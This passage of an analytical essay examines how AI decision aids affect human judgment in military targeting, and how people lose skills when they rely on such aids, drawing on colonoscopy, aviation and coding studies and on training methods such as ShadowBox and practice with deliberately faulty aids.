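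Whatever the reason, this was a poor place to save time. By Cohen's quick test of when to stop and think, someone should have checked the entry, because the building had stood in the same place for more than ten years and would still be there after a check. Planners may have wanted to hit all the targets at once, before Iran could react, but they could have left out the entries with unresolved warnings and struck them a day later.

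### Using the saved time to check

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The experiments on recommendations support them, at least where the person approving has little time and no separate evidence. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress, in a hierarchy and against a deadline. DASH came closer than most tests to showing this because it put real crews under pressure, but its headline figures didn't include the crews.

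Some targeting experts would like software to cross-check every target against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, according to The Decoder. If software flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets, people would have 50 to examine. At 30 minutes each, that would take 25 hours instead of 500. Reviewers could then give those 50 the attention they can't give to all 1,000. Flagging anomalies also suits the way experts think better than listing many options does, because a flag gives them a specific reason to doubt their first reading.

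The target software reportedly displayed warnings before the strike on Minab, and people ignored them. A warning that a hurried officer can dismiss in a second will fail when the pace is highest. A stricter design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had checked current imagery and cleared the target. That would sometimes delay an attack on a real military target, and commanders would have to agree to such delays in advance, before a deadline made them seem unacceptable.

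Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing harm to civilians, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Even if the software saves reviewers time, they can't get better at approving if they never learn which of their approvals were wrong.

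## Whether aids wear away the experience that fast judgment needs

An aid that makes most of a crew's judgments may also deprive the crew of the practice that fast recognition depends on. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts recognise a situation by matching it to patterns they know.
2. They learn those patterns by judging many cases and finding out whether they were right.
3. If an aid makes the judgments, people judge fewer cases themselves.
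4. They therefore learn fewer patterns, or forget the ones they had.
5. This makes them worse at catching the aid's mistakes, and at working without it when it fails.

The fire studies support the first step, but practice teaches people to recognise patterns reliably only if the cues are regular and the feedback is clear. Air-defence crews almost never see a real attack, so an aid can't take away much real experience of recognising one.

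How people use an aid determines whether they judge fewer cases themselves. Suppose a radar operator classifies 1,000 contacts a year and an aid takes over nine in ten. Over a two-year posting, the operator then makes 200 judgments instead of 2,000. If the operator has to give an answer before seeing the aid's, they still make all 2,000.

The danger is also greater for beginners. A veteran of hundreds of fires is unlikely to forget within a few months what a house fire looks like, but a recruit who starts with an aid may never learn. In 1997 Klein expected new information technology to make the Army rely more on soldiers' decision skills, because the technology would keep forcing them to improvise. If aids reduce practice, soldiers will be less skilled at making decisions when they need that skill more.

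### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

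| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies almost doubled after Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

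Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The detection rate with AI on is another reason for doubt. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of about 8 percentage points. The same gain would have taken these doctors to around 36 percent, but they reached only 25.3 percent, lower than their rate without AI a few months earlier. A change in the patients or the workload would explain why both rates were low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse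 at working without it.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten the patterns they had learned. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and in the second period they still did about four-fifths as many unaided examinations as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors using such an AI moved their eyes less. Inattention can be as dangerous as forgetting, but it can begin sooner and should be easier to reverse.

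### The follow-up studies

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

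| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The ratio in the Polish study was about 0.7, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although a smaller one is possible. However, AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

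Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may occur only while doctors are still using AI on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on this. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a small loss, but a fall as large as the one in Poland should have been visible.

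An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues, who call their work hypothesis-generating.

A loss of unaided skill may also be worth accepting if the aid is good and nearly always available. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose by 4.2 points at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the 97 that didn't. If using AI raises detection by 4.2 points when it is on but leaves it 6 points lower when it is off, doctors find more adenomas overall as long as it is off less than about 41 percent of the time.

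Armed forces can't rely on that calculation, because an enemy can choose when the aid fails. A crew is most likely to lose its aid to jamming during an attack, when unaided judgment matters most.

### Pilots, accountants and programmers

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on these tasks.

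This is closer to what the argument predicts, because the weak skills were the ones a pilot needs when the automation is wrong. But the experiment didn't test the pilots before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice is a much more plausible cause of forgetting than three months with an aid that was often off.

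The same article covers a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it is evidence about beginners failing to acquire a skill and doesn't show whether experts lose skills they already have.

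### The missing military measurement

No armed force seems to have published a comparable study of its crews' unaided judgment before and after they adopted an AI aid. The closest case is the Patriot crews, but the Army gave them automation and also reduced their experience and training, so their errors can't show what automation did by itself. The Air Force's DASH experiments compared crews with software, but didn't test whether regular users of the software became worse at planning without it.

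Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Air Force Times in July 2026 that when people with combat experience leave, "that judgment leaves with them". He was talking about retirement, not AI, but the officers who replace them may train with aids from the start and will have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

A military could collect the missing data cheaply in simulators. In a letter responding to the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that practising a task less can be harmless once a tool does it reliably, provided institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it off. An air-defence unit could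 do the same by switching off its aid in randomly chosen exercises.

### More practice than a career provides

AI might also increase experience by giving people more realistic practice. A crew that ran four of the Navy's 25-minute TADMUS scenarios a week for 48 weeks would judge more than 2,000 contacts that needed attention. The crew could also learn the right answers immediately, which it seldom can at sea.

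Simulation has long been able to do this in principle, but it needs people to write the scenarios, play the other side and explain the mistakes. Klein and Borders report in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016) that the Army and Marine Corps built mock villages to train troops for Afghanistan and Iraq. The villages seemed valuable, but they were expensive, needed many role players and took a long time to arrange. AI could presumably play many of those roles in a simulator and vary the scenario each time.

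There is little evidence so far that game-based training improves fast military judgment. Military Times' *Inside the Marine Corps Call of Duty training experiment* (2026) quotes a participant who said it improved communication and decision-making. Her praise is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well Marines make decisions after the training.

Evidence from schools suggests that the design of an AI trainer strongly affects how much people learn from it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48 percent higher than a control group during practice, but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Students with a tutor designed to make them work through the problems scored 127 percent higher than the control group during practice and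 no lower on the exam. Practice scores greatly overstated what both AI groups had learned, so a simulator's own scores would be poor evidence that it works.

Simulated practice can also teach the wrong patterns, such as expecting an attack every time. If the same AI model generates the simulated enemy and runs the aid, crews may learn to overlook the same things the model does instead of learning to catch them.

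### Training people to recognise more

Tactical decision games are a much older way to supply extra cases. Players read about a battlefield situation, write their orders under some time pressure, and then hear experts debate the solutions. Biggs and Anderson (2025) write in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* that militaries seldom score these games, so it is hard to tell how much players improve. They suggest teaching beginners the format with a sample order, then scoring the beginners' own orders against a checklist of what an order should contain, and then comparing their answers with an expert's. After that, beginners would answer questions about how changes in the situation would affect the plan. The open debate would come last because it might overwhelm them earlier.

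ShadowBox training has better measured results. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed the original method. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a set of actions, goals or cues and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they missed. The experts only have to give their rankings and reasons once, so the method can reach many trainees.

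| Trainees | Training | Better match to the experts than the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 29 new fire lieutenants | One day | 18% |
| 59 Marines | Three hours on paper | 28% |
| 30 soldiers | One hour on a tablet | 21% |

The lieutenants who saw the experts' answers averaged 86.9 points on the last scenario, compared with 73.6 for those who didn't. Calculated from the published test statistic, the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, very large for a day's training. However, Hintze didn't adjust for how well each group did at the start. The Marines and soldiers were learning to deal with civilians without antagonising them, not to make decisions in combat.

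All three results measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Trainees also ranked a list of options, whereas a commander has to recognise a situation and think of an action. Trainees could get better at predicting the panel's answers without getting faster or more accurate at a real incident. Klein and Borders worked for the company that develops the training, so an independent test with known outcomes would be especially useful. They believe that tactical decision games work even better when a skilled instructor runs them, but they have no data for this.

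### Practising with an aid that makes mistakes

None of this training specifically teaches people to catch an aid's errors, and ordinary use provides little practice. An operator who handles 1,000 contacts a year with an aid that is 99.9 percent accurate will encounter about one error a year, and may never learn that it was an error. Trainers can provide more practice by making the aid fail on purpose.

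Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but many still checked too little. The people who checked least also tended to follow a wrong diagnosis. Because the experiment had so few participants, it is much stronger evidence that the training changes how people check than that it prevents wrong decisions.

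This kind of practice may help more than a warning. The Army told Patriot crews that the system could be wrong, yet similar errors still occurred in tests. Stress-exposure training could include faulty aids, since crews will often have to catch real errors while frightened or short of time.

Choosing how often the training aid should fail is difficult. If it is wrong in one case in five but the real aid is wrong in one in a thousand, crews may learn to overrule good advice, which would be especially dangerous during a missile attack. Trainers should score crews on accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, and tell them how much more often the training aid fails than the real one.
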